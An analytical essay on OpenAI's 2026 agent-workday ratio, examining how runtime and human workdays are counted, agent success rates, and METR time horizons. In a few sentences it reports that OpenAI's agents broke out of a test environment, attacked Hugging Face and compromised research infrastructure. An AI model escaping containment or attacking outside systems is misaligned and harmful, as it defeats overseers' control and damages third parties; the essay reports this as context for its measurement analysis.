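# OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays: how it is built, what it measures and how it compares with other measures of AI's part in research

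## What OpenAI reported in September 2026

The agent-workday ratio compares the time that AI agents spend running inside an organization with the time that its people spend working. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a code editor, with or without a person watching. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the ratio for its own research organization was 3.1 in mid-August, meaning 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work.

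OpenAI published the figure on Sunday, 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, a post subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*. According to the post, as of mid-August "the research organization" as a whole "uses 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor", measured in standard eight-hour days.

"Effort" is an unfortunate word, because a reader who sees the sentence by itself could easily take it to mean exertion, or even work accomplished. The sentences just before it make the meaning clear. They say that until June 2026 "total agent runtime across the research organization" was still below total human labor, and that this has since changed. The 3.1 figure continues that comparison, so it measures running time. It would be the same if every agent had failed at its task, or if a person could have done each task in five minutes. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second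 *Research acceleration* (2026) post, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which rightly listed agent usage under "Inputs" and kept "Outputs" for things like lines of code and experiments.

Journalists had already disagreed about this by then. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in Fortune that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day that the human researchers work. OpenAI did not claim this. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, read the post more carefully. She explained that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of runtime, summed over all agents, for each eight-hour human day, and that this total does not establish any particular gain in productivity. OpenAI has sometimes made the misreading easier. Its business essay from the same month, *The work now within reach*, repeats the 3.1 sentence in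 an argument about how much more work customers can now afford to do. The essay replaces the sentence about runtime that comes before it in the research post with one about infrastructure problems that agents have resolved.

### Agents, subagents, tokens and inference

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of usage data by Johnston, Holtz and other OpenAI staff and business-school academics, distinguishes agentic tools from chatbots, which answer questions that users type. With an agentic tool, the user hands over a task of several steps, and the system can inspect files, run commands and create or change things to complete it.

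A coding agent is a tool of this kind for software. *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (Park, 2026), a Korean guide to the September post, explains that a person states a goal in ordinary language and the agent then reads the repository (the project's store of code), edits the code, runs the tests and reports the results. The usual coding agent inside OpenAI is Codex, which people outside the company can also use.

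Agents can start other agents, called subagents. Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a training run crashed. The agent might start one subagent to go through the logs, another to compare the code with last week's version, and a third to rerun the step that failed. That single request would involve four agents, possibly all running at the same time. OpenAI includes subagents when it reports how many agents a researcher has running at once.

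An agent runs on a language model that repeatedly reads and writes text in tokens, units of about a short word or part of one. Companies that sell access to models bill by the token. Inference is running a finished model to produce tokens, and training is the earlier process that makes the model. OpenAI's researchers use inference, through the agents that help them, to train the next model. The September post also prices that inference at more than $600 a day for the median researcher by mid-August, but spending may not change in proportion to runtime.

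### What the researchers do all day

The post uses "researcher" for any member of the research organization, including some people who build its infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. The human workdays in the ratio, like the agent-workdays, are therefore not all spent on science.

Much of the job is engineering, even for the scientists. OpenAI describes a labor-intensive process for getting an improvement into one of its core models. For example, a researcher may suspect that training a model on mathematics problems in a different way would make it better at mathematics. Coming up with the idea may take an afternoon, but the researcher then has to write evaluations, which are tests that show whether the model has improved, and the software to try the idea at scale. During the training run, someone has to catch bugs and watch for unsafe behavior. If the result holds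 up, someone still has to fit the change into a core training run alongside everyone else's changes. A problem at any of these steps can delay the whole process.

To see which parts of research its agents do, OpenAI used a classification from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the development of AI. It divides the work of a leading AI lab into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analyzing results, and communicating them. OpenAI then sorted its coding agents' tokens by kind of work. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Token counts are an imperfect guide to hours, because an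 agent that writes little may run for a long time. But if hours are even roughly proportional to tokens, very little of the agent time counted in the 3.1 figure went to deciding what OpenAI should study next.

According to the post, several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. Getting help without waiting for the next session is a real benefit to researchers, but a count of agent hours would be an odd way to measure it.

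### The automated research intern

The September post also settled an earlier promise. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set two goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman preferred such goals to a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In remarks quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and proposed defining an automated researcher instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. He also said OpenAI might completely fail at the goals.

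OpenAI says it has reached the intern goal, "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not require the system to do everything a human intern does, such as learn the job, notice things nobody asked about and perhaps one day run the project. Pachocki had warned in the livestream that the planned system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", a remark quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

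OpenAI's definition of the intern has also become narrower. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, an account of the livestream, described the intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research. Altman himself announced that it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run models. The September definition covers only the tasks the system can do, with no condition about acceleration or scale. OpenAI says elsewhere in the post that it believes agents are speeding up its research, but it did not include this in the definition.

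OpenAI does not say which measurements it used to decide that the goal had been met. The most relevant evidence in the post is a set of success rates for tasks of different lengths and figures for how often people had to step in. OpenAI gives no pass mark and no fixed set of tasks on which the system had to succeed.

The 3.1 ratio measures how much OpenAI used its agents, while the research intern goal concerns what an agent can do. The ratio was therefore not the test of that goal, although the two announcements came together and headlines conflated them. Agents that ran for thirty hours per human workday would not meet the goal if they failed at every task. A single system that reliably finished three-day research tasks would meet it, even if staff rarely used it and the ratio was close to zero.

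The goal for March 2028 is more ambitious, and OpenAI reports "strong progress" toward it. The description of this goal has also changed. The Decoder described a fully autonomous researcher that would run its own projects, while the September post describes a system that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning, the technique behind current models, and alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. OpenAI says that, for now, people still set the research goals, choose which findings to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system.

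### Why OpenAI published, and what it warned about

OpenAI says it published the figures because people outside the labs need to know how the most capable systems are changing research inside them. It argues that AGI can benefit everyone only if it is subject to democratic control, and that the public needs this information to debate the subject. OpenAI hopes to encourage other companies to disclose similar figures and to help the field move toward shared standards of measurement. It thinks the law should require companies, itself included, to track their progress toward "RSI" in public.

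The post never expands the abbreviation RSI, as Willison points out in his weblog note *Research acceleration* (2026). It stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. People use the term for quite different degrees of this. OpenAI's June policy paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), describes early signs of RSI in today's systems, "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". By that standard, a coding agent that saves a researcher an hour is already a small contribution. Kahn sets a much more demanding standard, explaining RSI as the use of models to design and build their successors with little human intervention. A high agent-workday ratio fits OpenAI's sense of the term but is poor evidence for RSI in Kahn's sense, because an hour of runtime adds the same amount to the total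 whether a person steers the agent throughout or leaves it to run unattended.

Beyond disclosure, the June paper also proposes that developers share their RSI measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, and that qualified outside assessors evaluate those measurements periodically. The September figures are OpenAI's measurements of itself, but the company deserves some credit for publishing them. As Park points out, leading labs often claim that their research is getting faster but seldom publish charts of what their own researchers spend on agents or how often the agents succeed.

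Park also finds the post an odd mixture of boast and explanation, and the summer's events explain much of that. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Three days later the research post appeared alongside an essay by Pachocki, *An Alien Mind*, which argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that the case for a slowdown was published at the same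 time as the numbers against it.

The ratio was rising quickly, so the figure of 3.1 is best quoted with its month, August. The ratio had been below 1 before June. Spending on agents began to climb steeply in late July, and Willison guesses that this was when employees gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (The Rundown AI, 2026), which covers the November follow-up, reports that by October agents were running for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

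OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary. It notes that its usage figures cover most but not all of the coding agents' activity, because the tools change so quickly. It also says that some indicators are easy to gather but hard to interpret, since nobody is sure how they relate to progress in research. Most importantly, it says the overall pace of research "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", because AI research has many potential bottlenecks, which are steps or resources that hold back the whole however fast the rest becomes. OpenAI thus does not believe that its research moves 3.1 times as fast as it did.

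OpenAI believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". The post presents this as an impression that many employees share, and describes the measurements as consistent with it. That is weak support, because rising runtime is consistent with a large acceleration, a small one, or a good deal of wasted computing. The employees may well be right, since they see the work every day, but people outside the company have only the published figures and must decide what they can infer from the figure of 3.1.

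## How agent runtime is turned into workdays

OpenAI has published a ratio and a unit, but not the calculation that connects them. Its wording implies a simple formula:

agent-workday ratio = (total agent runtime in hours ÷ 8) ÷ human workdays

Both totals cover the same people and the same period. Suppose ten people work for one day and the agents they start run for a total of 248 hours. Dividing by eight gives 31 agent-workdays, and dividing that by the ten human workdays gives a ratio of 3.1, or 24.8 agent-hours per human workday.

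Very different patterns of use can produce the same total runtime. The ten people would log 240 agent-hours in a day if each ran three agents for eight hours, or if each ran one agent around the clock. The total would also be 240 if one person ran ten agents around the clock and the other nine ran none.

OpenAI has not said when its agents run. The investor Tunguz likens the ratio to paying for a second and a third shift, and three eight-hour shifts do fill a day, but three agents working alongside each person during office hours would give the same ratio.

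The eight in the formula is a convention. If OpenAI also counts each human workday as eight hours, the eights cancel, and the ratio is agent-hours per human hour. The source note for the figure in OpenAI's business essay adds only the date and the length of the day (a "Stanford 8-hour workday", presumably a slip for "standard"). OpenAI has published neither total, so nobody outside the company can recompute the ratio, but outsiders can still examine how much each input could change it.

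### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a researcher asks an agent at five in the afternoon to start a training run and summarize the results. The agent spends ten minutes setting up the run, which takes six hours, and then five minutes writing the summary. The researcher reads it at nine the next morning. The agent's runtime could be counted as the 15 minutes it spent working, the six hours and 15 minutes it took to finish the task, or the 16 hours between the request and the researcher reading the summary.

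The agent's runtime is 15 minutes (0.03 agent-workdays) if only its reading and writing count. It is 6.25 hours (0.78 agent-workdays) if waiting for the training run also counts, and 16 hours (2 agent-workdays) if all the time until the researcher comes back counts.

The methods note appended to OpenAI's September post does not define runtime. The nearest published definition comes from the June study of Codex usage by Johnston and colleagues. Their unit is the turn, which is roughly one user request and everything the agent does in response. For each turn, they add up the time between request and response for every completed exchange with the model. They include gaps of up to thirty minutes between responses, so that reasoning and waiting for a tool both count. They exclude longer gaps because these often mean the agent was waiting for the user or had paused. They also exclude non-interactive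 turns, such as those started by a batch script.

The thirty-minute limit is a sensible compromise, but it can produce very different runtimes for the same research task. In the training-run example, if the agent starts the run and is inactive until it finishes, the six-hour gap is excluded and only fifteen minutes count. If the agent checks the run every twenty minutes, no gap reaches the limit, and all six and a quarter hours count. The researcher gets the same summary either way, but the regular checks make the counted runtime twenty-five times as long. Such cases are not rare, because OpenAI's researchers increasingly have agents monitor their runs.

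Counting the time agents spend waiting can overstate their labor. A person can wait in only one place at a time, but a researcher can leave six agents watching six training runs overnight with very little attention, and it would be strange to count that as six nights of labor. There is still a case for counting waiting time, because a human workday also includes waiting, sometimes for the same run, and nobody subtracts it. Publishing two totals for the ratio, one with waiting time and one without, could avoid the problem.

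Under the June definition, higher latency would also raise measured runtime. When OpenAI's servers are busy, responses take longer to arrive, so the same work would count as more hours even though the researchers would get their results later.

Excluding batch scripts probably matters more in research than in most other jobs. Suppose a researcher writes a short script that has a thousand agents each spend an hour reading a transcript. That adds 125 agent-workdays if OpenAI counts scripted runs, but none if it follows the June study. In an organization of a thousand people, counting that one script would raise the day's ratio by about 0.13, and a few colleagues doing the same could raise it much further.

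OpenAI does not say that its August figure of 3.1 uses the June definition. Reusing it would have been natural, since both analyses draw on the company's own usage records and are less than three months apart, but the definition is still only an informed guess about what the figure counts.

### Heavy users, concurrency and subagents

In their June study, Johnston and colleagues also found that agent-hours were spread unevenly across OpenAI's workforce. On 11 June 2026, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, or about 0.3 agent-workdays. Employees at the 99th percentile were averaging about 71 hours a day, or nearly nine agent-workdays, which is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Their daily total had risen by almost 88% since 7 April.

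These figures cover everyone at OpenAI with an active account that day, including lawyers and recruiters, so they do not describe the research organization, but they do show why an average can mislead. The agent-workday ratio is a mean, one total divided by another, so a few heavy users can pull it well above the typical person's ratio. If half of a team ran agents for 5 hours a day and the other half for 44.6 hours, the team's ratio would be 3.1, while individual ratios would be about 0.6 or 5.6. OpenAI has published its researchers' median spending on agents, but not their median agent runtime.

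Totals like 71 hours are possible because of concurrency, the number of agents one person has running at the same time. Johnston and colleagues counted turns in different threads, or separate workspaces, as concurrent if they overlapped for more than thirty seconds, then took each user's peak over the week before 11 June. Among users at OpenAI, 10.7% never ran more than one agent at once and 28.6% ran five or more at some point, but outside the company 67.4% of users on business accounts and 63.9% of those on personal accounts never ran two agents together.

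A weekly peak is a poor guide to total runtime, however. Somebody who runs five agents for one minute on Tuesday, and otherwise works alone, has a peak of five but far fewer agent-hours than somebody who runs two agents all week. High peaks show that people at OpenAI have learned to run agents in parallel, but they cannot confirm the ratio.

In its September post, OpenAI measures concurrency differently. It includes subagents and uses daily rather than weekly peaks. It reports that the number of researchers running four or more agents at once is increasing. The June and September figures do not form a single series, because they differ in population, period and treatment of subagents.

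This concurrency chart is the only result for which OpenAI states that subagents count. It describes runtime only as "total agent runtime", which would naturally include subagents. The June definition makes this less certain, because Johnston and colleagues credit each user with the turns that the user initiates, and a subagent's turn is initiated by an agent.

The difference could be large. In the earlier example of the crashed training run, suppose the three subagents work in parallel for half an hour while the parent agent waits. The job takes two hours of runtime if everything counts, an hour and a half if the parent's waiting does not, and half an hour if only the parent counts. Under the most inclusive rule, an update that made agents delegate more readily would also raise the ratio, even if researchers' requests stayed the same.

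### What counts as a human workday

OpenAI has not defined the human side of the ratio either. It may have multiplied the number of people in its research organization by the number of working days, or used a record of the hours they worked. The first method is more likely, because salaried researchers do not usually fill in timesheets.

A headcount treats everyone as working a standard day. If OpenAI's researchers in fact work ten hours a day, then 24.8 agent-hours accompany ten human hours, and the ratio in hours falls to 2.48. Holidays have the opposite effect. Mid-August is a popular time to be away, and if one person in ten was on leave but still in the headcount, the ratio for the people actually at work would be 3.4. (This assumes that the absentees had not left a great many agents running.)

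Agents can run at night and on weekends, while people mostly work five days a week, so the ratio depends on whether weekend runtime is counted. Suppose agents run for 20 hours per person on each weekday and 12 hours on each weekend day, or 124 hours a week. Dividing that total by five eight-hour human workdays gives a ratio of 3.1, while counting only weekday runtime gives 2.5. OpenAI does not say which method it used, or whether it measured a single working day, which would leave weekends out.

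Even a count limited to weekdays might include weekend hours. Johnston and colleagues assign a turn's full length to the day it begins, so a job that runs from Friday evening until Sunday adds all its hours to Friday.

The image of one agent running around the clock for every researcher also depends on this choice. If the 124 hours are the total for a full week of 168 hours, an average of 0.74 agents per person are running at any moment. This is the same amount of activity as a ratio of 3.1.

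### Which people and which agents

OpenAI defines "researcher" broadly, and the net effect on the ratio is unclear. A project manager who rarely starts an agent lowers the ratio by adding a human workday and almost no runtime, while an infrastructure engineer with a dozen agents repairing failed jobs raises it. If one fifth of the organization used no agents, the ratio for everyone else would be 3.9.

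The ratio can also change when the organization's boundaries shift. If OpenAI moved a team of heavy agent users from its product division into research, the ratio would rise that day even if nobody changed how they worked. Company statistics often have this problem, and the usual remedy is to report the number of people covered. OpenAI does not do so for the ratio.

Gaps in OpenAI's records of agent usage make the ratio too low. If the records covered 80% of actual runtime, the full ratio would be about 3.9. Coverage may also change from month to month, which is a bigger problem. If a company improved its records from 80% to 95% of usage, its ratio would rise from 3.1 to 3.7 even if actual usage stayed flat.

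Some agents may have no obvious owner. For example, a team could set up an agent that automatically reviews every proposed change to its code. This agent works for the research organization, but a method that credits runtime to individual users might not count it.

### How far the choices move the figure

The table below is illustrative. Each row starts from the published ratio and changes the assumptions named in that row. The changed assumptions are not OpenAI's.

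| Assumption | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio as published | 24.8 ÷ 8 | 3.10 |
| Agents are idle for 40% of their runtime, and idle time does not count | 3.10 × 0.6 | 1.86 |
| People work ten-hour days | 24.8 ÷ 10 | 2.48 |
| Both 40% idle time and ten-hour human days | (24.8 × 0.6) ÷ 10 | 1.49 |
| Subagents supply half of the runtime, and only agents started by people count | 3.10 × 0.5 | 1.55 |
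| The records cover 80% of actual runtime | 3.10 ÷ 0.8 | 3.88 |
| Agents do the same tasks in half the time | 3.10 × 0.5 | 1.55 |
| Agent time covers seven days, human time five | (24.8 × 5) ÷ 168 | 0.74 agents running per person, on average |

The last row is in a different unit from the others. It restates the published figure and does not correct it.

No single change in the table brings the ratio below 1, but some combinations do. With 40% idle time, ten-hour human days and subagents left out, the ratio is about 0.7. Readers may infer from the September post that agents now work more hours than people at OpenAI. That is true under OpenAI's definitions, whatever they are, but might be false under others that are equally reasonable. Other adjustments would raise the ratio, so 3.1 could well be an underestimate. Without the two totals and the rules behind them, it is impossible to say whether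 3.1 is more likely to be too high or too low.

### A faster agent lowers the ratio

The problem in the row on speed would remain even if OpenAI published every definition, because a faster model can lower the ratio without reducing the work done. Suppose that for each human workday, agents complete ten tasks that take 2.48 hours each. Runtime is 24.8 hours and the ratio is 3.1. OpenAI then introduces a model that does each task equally well in 1.24 hours. The same ten tasks now take 12.4 hours, so the ratio drops to 1.55 even though researchers get the same results sooner.

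The ratio can also rise without the agents getting more work done. A model that reasons for twice as long before reaching the same answer would double the ratio to 6.2. So would a test suite that had become twice as slow, if the agents spent all their time waiting for it.

Researchers would probably give a faster agent more to do, so the ratio might not fall at all. It might even rise if they found enough new uses for the agent. The increase would then reflect the extra tasks minus the time saved, and nobody could separate the two from the ratio alone. Human workdays are much less vulnerable to this problem, because models sometimes double their working speed from one month to the next and people do not. OpenAI's researchers seem to have gained access to a new model in the middle of the period that the figures cover.

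### From below 1 to 3.1, and on to October

OpenAI has given few data points showing how the ratio has changed over time. Use of agents had been growing from a low base since late 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in the research department produced 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, though token counts do not measure hours of runtime.

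For the months before August, OpenAI says only that the ratio was below 1 until June. If it was just below 1 at the end of May, it tripled in eleven weeks, doubling about every seven weeks, and if it was lower, it grew faster than that.

This growth is stronger evidence than the level, because an error that changes every month's figure by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth. If OpenAI counts too much idle time, for example, and a stricter rule would cut every month's runtime by 40%, the August ratio would fall to 1.86. The May ratio would also fall by 40%, so the ratio would still have tripled.

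Several of the likely errors did not stay constant. Monitoring work, which involves a lot of waiting, grew during 2026, and the tools changed so quickly that OpenAI warned its records were incomplete. Part of the measured increase could therefore come from a change in what an agent-hour contains. This is unlikely to explain all of a threefold rise in under three months, especially since other measures of use were also climbing.

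The ratio depends heavily on the date chosen because agent use is growing so fast. Emberson estimated the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* by fitting a trend to the value of the agents' work at public prices. If runtime grew at the same rate, the ratio would have been about 2.2 at the start of August and 4.4 at the end.

The mid-August ratio of 3.1 might be a single day's value or an average over a week or longer. Johnston and colleagues, for example, use the preceding 28 days for many of their token figures. The past month's average of a quantity that doubles monthly is about 72% of the latest day's value, so if 3.1 were such an average, the latest day's ratio would have been about 4.3.

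The measurement was also taken at an unusual time. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It then restored the service with significant new restrictions, and teams had to rebuild their workflows around them. On 7 August, it required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%.

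The weeks around the measurement were not typical, but those numbers concern training, and OpenAI does not say how the disruption affected its coding agents. Researchers give agents jobs like rebuilding workflows, so that work may have raised the agents' runtime, while restrictions on the newest model may have lowered it.

In November, OpenAI published a section on internal agent usage and another comparing agent usage with human labor costs. The October average, in the same unit used in September, was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. This is nearly double the earlier figure of 3.1, but that may not mean the ratio itself nearly doubled.

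That may be right, but the September ratio of 3.1 is per workday of human labor, while the October figure of 5.7 is per researcher per day. That day could be a working day or a calendar day. If it is a working day, the two figures are directly comparable, apart from any allowance for leave. If it is a calendar day, each researcher's agents ran for about 40 agent-workdays a week, or 8 for each of five human workdays.

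The choice determines whether growth slowed. If October means the middle of the month, a rise from 3.1 to 5.7 implies that runtime doubled every ten weeks, noticeably more slowly than over the summer. A rise from 3.1 to 8 implies a doubling a little faster than every seven weeks, which is about the minimum rate for June to August. Under either reading, runtime grew more slowly than spending, which Emberson found doubled monthly. Monthly doubling would have taken the ratio to 12.4 by mid-October.

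## How much human work an hour of agent runtime replaces

An agent can take more or less time on a task than a person would, so even a precise count of runtime would not measure how much human work the agents did.

Kahn's phrase "three days of research output" assumes that an average hour of agent runtime produces as much research as an average hour of a researcher's time. OpenAI has published nothing that supports this one-to-one rate, and it would be quite a coincidence if it were correct. The mistake is easy to make, and Kahn makes it despite quoting OpenAI's own sentence accurately a few paragraphs later.

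The same article makes the reverse mistake of treating human time as agent time. OpenAI found that people had to step in during more than half of the successful "4-8 hour tasks", where the hours are an estimate of how long a person would take. Kahn describes these as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but an agent might finish one in forty minutes or run all night.

### From agent-hours to human hours

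Getting from running time to human work takes several more numbers. One is the human-time estimate, meaning how long a skilled person would need for a task without AI. The others are how often agents succeed and how much of people's own time the agents use up:

human hours replaced = sum over tasks of (human-time estimate × chance of success) − human time spent instructing, checking and repairing

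Runtime does not appear in this formula at all. It matters only because it limits how many tasks the agents can get through.

Suppose every task would take a person three hours and agents succeed 46% of the time, which was OpenAI's October figure for tasks of two to four hours. Each attempt then replaces 3 × 0.46 = 1.38 human hours on average. The number of attempts that fit into the 24.8 agent-hours for each human workday depends on how long each attempt runs.

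| Runtime per attempt | Attempts in 24.8 agent-hours | Human hours replaced, before deductions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 49.6 | 68.4 |
| 83 minutes | 18.0 | 24.8 |
| 4 hours | 6.2 | 8.6 |

With half-hour attempts, 3.1 agent-workdays replace about 68 human hours, or eight and a half human workdays, and Kahn's three days would be far too low. With four-hour attempts, they replace about 9 hours, or just over one workday. The ratio matches the human work replaced only if attempts last about 83 minutes. OpenAI's September post does not report how long agents run on a typical task, so readers cannot tell which row is most accurate.

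The deductions make the top row hard to believe. Somebody has to set up nearly fifty attempts a day and check the results, which allows less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day, even if they do nothing else. Few people could properly describe a three-hour research task and judge the result in that time.

On a more plausible day, a researcher might spend four hours managing agents, at fifteen minutes per attempt, and so make 16 attempts. To add up to 24.8 agent-hours, each attempt must run for about an hour and a half. Together they would replace 22 human hours, or 18 after subtracting the researcher's four. The fifteen minutes is a guess, but human attention does limit how many short tasks a person can hand out. An organization with a high ratio must therefore have agents that run for a long time on each task, agents that find work for other agents, or people who don't check the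 agents' work very much.

Delegating the three-hour task loses time, however fast the agent is, if a person spends more than 83 minutes per attempt on instructions, checks and repairs. Complaints about bad output from agents are often about the time this work takes. The Rundown AI reports that researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November post criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

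The sum also has to count tasks, not attempts. Suppose a researcher gives the same three-hour problem to four agents and keeps whichever answer works. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds 91% of the time, so together they replace 2.7 human hours. Counting each attempt separately would give 5.5 hours. Either way, the runtime is four times that of a single attempt. Assuming independence overstates the chance of success, since four copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places.

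### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

For its September post, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier" to sort researchers' tasks into time bands by how long a person would probably take, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several time bands. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain and data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

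OpenAI is right to leave out small samples, but its exclusion of uncertain outcomes is harder to assess because it does not say how many there were. If the classifier left 30% of tasks undecided and rated half of the rest as successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The excluded tasks are probably not a random sample, because it is much easier to check whether an agent fixed a failing test than whether it correctly advised a researcher to abandon an idea. If agents do worse on tasks that are hard to check, as other evidence suggests, the published rates are too high.

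The classifier also supplies both numbers that the conversion formula multiplies, the human time and the outcome. OpenAI published no comparison with researchers' own verdicts in the post. If the classifier had even a modest tendency to accept work because it looks plausible, the total would be too high.

During the six months before the September post, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one intervention, in which a person corrected or redirected the agent. The agent may still save most of the researcher's time. If a six-hour task takes fifteen minutes to explain, two fifteen-minute interventions and half an hour to check, the researcher spends an hour and a quarter and saves four hours and three quarters. But an intervention can also take an afternoon of debugging, and OpenAI didn't report how long the interventions took.

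OpenAI's November post used an updated method and reported how often agents succeeded without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for March and October. The last two columns below show how much human work an average attempt replaced, calculated by multiplying each rate by the midpoint of its band (three or six hours).

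| Human-time estimate | Unassisted success, March | Unassisted success, October | Human hours per attempt, March | Human hours per attempt, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.8 | 2.1 |

By October, an attempt at a longer task replaced more human work on average than an attempt at a shorter one, although it failed more often. Between March and October, the average amount of human work an attempt replaced roughly doubled in one task-length band and nearly tripled in the other. If attempts ran for about as long in October as in March, each agent-hour replaced more human work than before, and the growth of the runtime ratio understates the growth in work done. If the newer models ran for three times as long on each task, the work replaced per agent-hour did not increase.

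These unassisted rates leave out a lot of useful work. If half of all successes in the four-to-eight-hour band still involved help in October, the overall success rate there would be about 70%, and many of the assisted successes would have saved time too. The formula should therefore either include assisted successes and subtract the time spent helping, or leave out both.

Udinmwen (2026) missed this distinction in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. According to the article's summary, agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". OpenAI estimated that from 1 August to 18 October agents succeeded without intervention on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and for serving models to users. The other 75% includes both failures and tasks that an agent finished after somebody helped.

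The 79% in Udinmwen's title is the unassisted success rate for monitoring training runs for problems. The rate is impressive, but it is very unclear how much human time the job would take. If an agent watches a ten-hour training run overnight and a person would have watched the whole run, the task is worth ten human hours, and at 79% success the agent replaces 7.9 of them. If a person would have only checked the charts occasionally, for half an hour in total, the agent replaces 0.4 hours. Since monitoring is a growing use, the amount of work OpenAI's agents replace may depend in good part on how the classifier counts watching and waiting.

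OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March does not measure improvement in the models alone. The effect could be large. For example, if a team divides its requests equally between monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time, its average success rate is 52%. If the team moves to four monitoring requests for every one about inference code, the average rises to 68% without any improvement in the agents.

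Researchers could equally have lowered the average by trying better models on tasks the old ones couldn't do, as people tend to. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users outside OpenAI who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. One such request is enough to count, and the figure includes failures, but it suggests that people were attempting more ambitious work. If OpenAI's researchers did the same, the doubling of the success rate would understate how much the models improved.

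Selection is less of a problem for the conversion formula, because the formula is meant to count the work that agents replaced and should therefore use the tasks people actually delegated. Selection matters when someone applies the 46% to work that nobody has delegated yet. Researchers presumably don't delegate tasks they expect agents to get wrong, so agents would do worse on a random three-hour piece of OpenAI's research.

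### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is also based on human time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people five hours.

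A five-hour horizon, like OpenAI's time bands, describes the size of the task. People often misread it as how long the model can run, but the model may need much less than five hours to do the task, or more.

Horizons have grown very quickly. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best model would reach a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

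She does not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The strongest models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had only guessed how long many of those would take a person, because timing people on week-long tasks is slow and expensive.

METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which also warns that these capabilities are becoming more difficult to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and the original plot had shown horizons doubling every four months.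 Extrapolating at that rate, a 12-hour horizon in early March would have become about 48 hours by early November, but this was not measured.

Progress was weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task its own staff do, and the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A research organization's work requires plenty of judgment, so a time horizon measured on tasks that a computer can score is a poor guide to how long a research task OpenAI's agents can handle.

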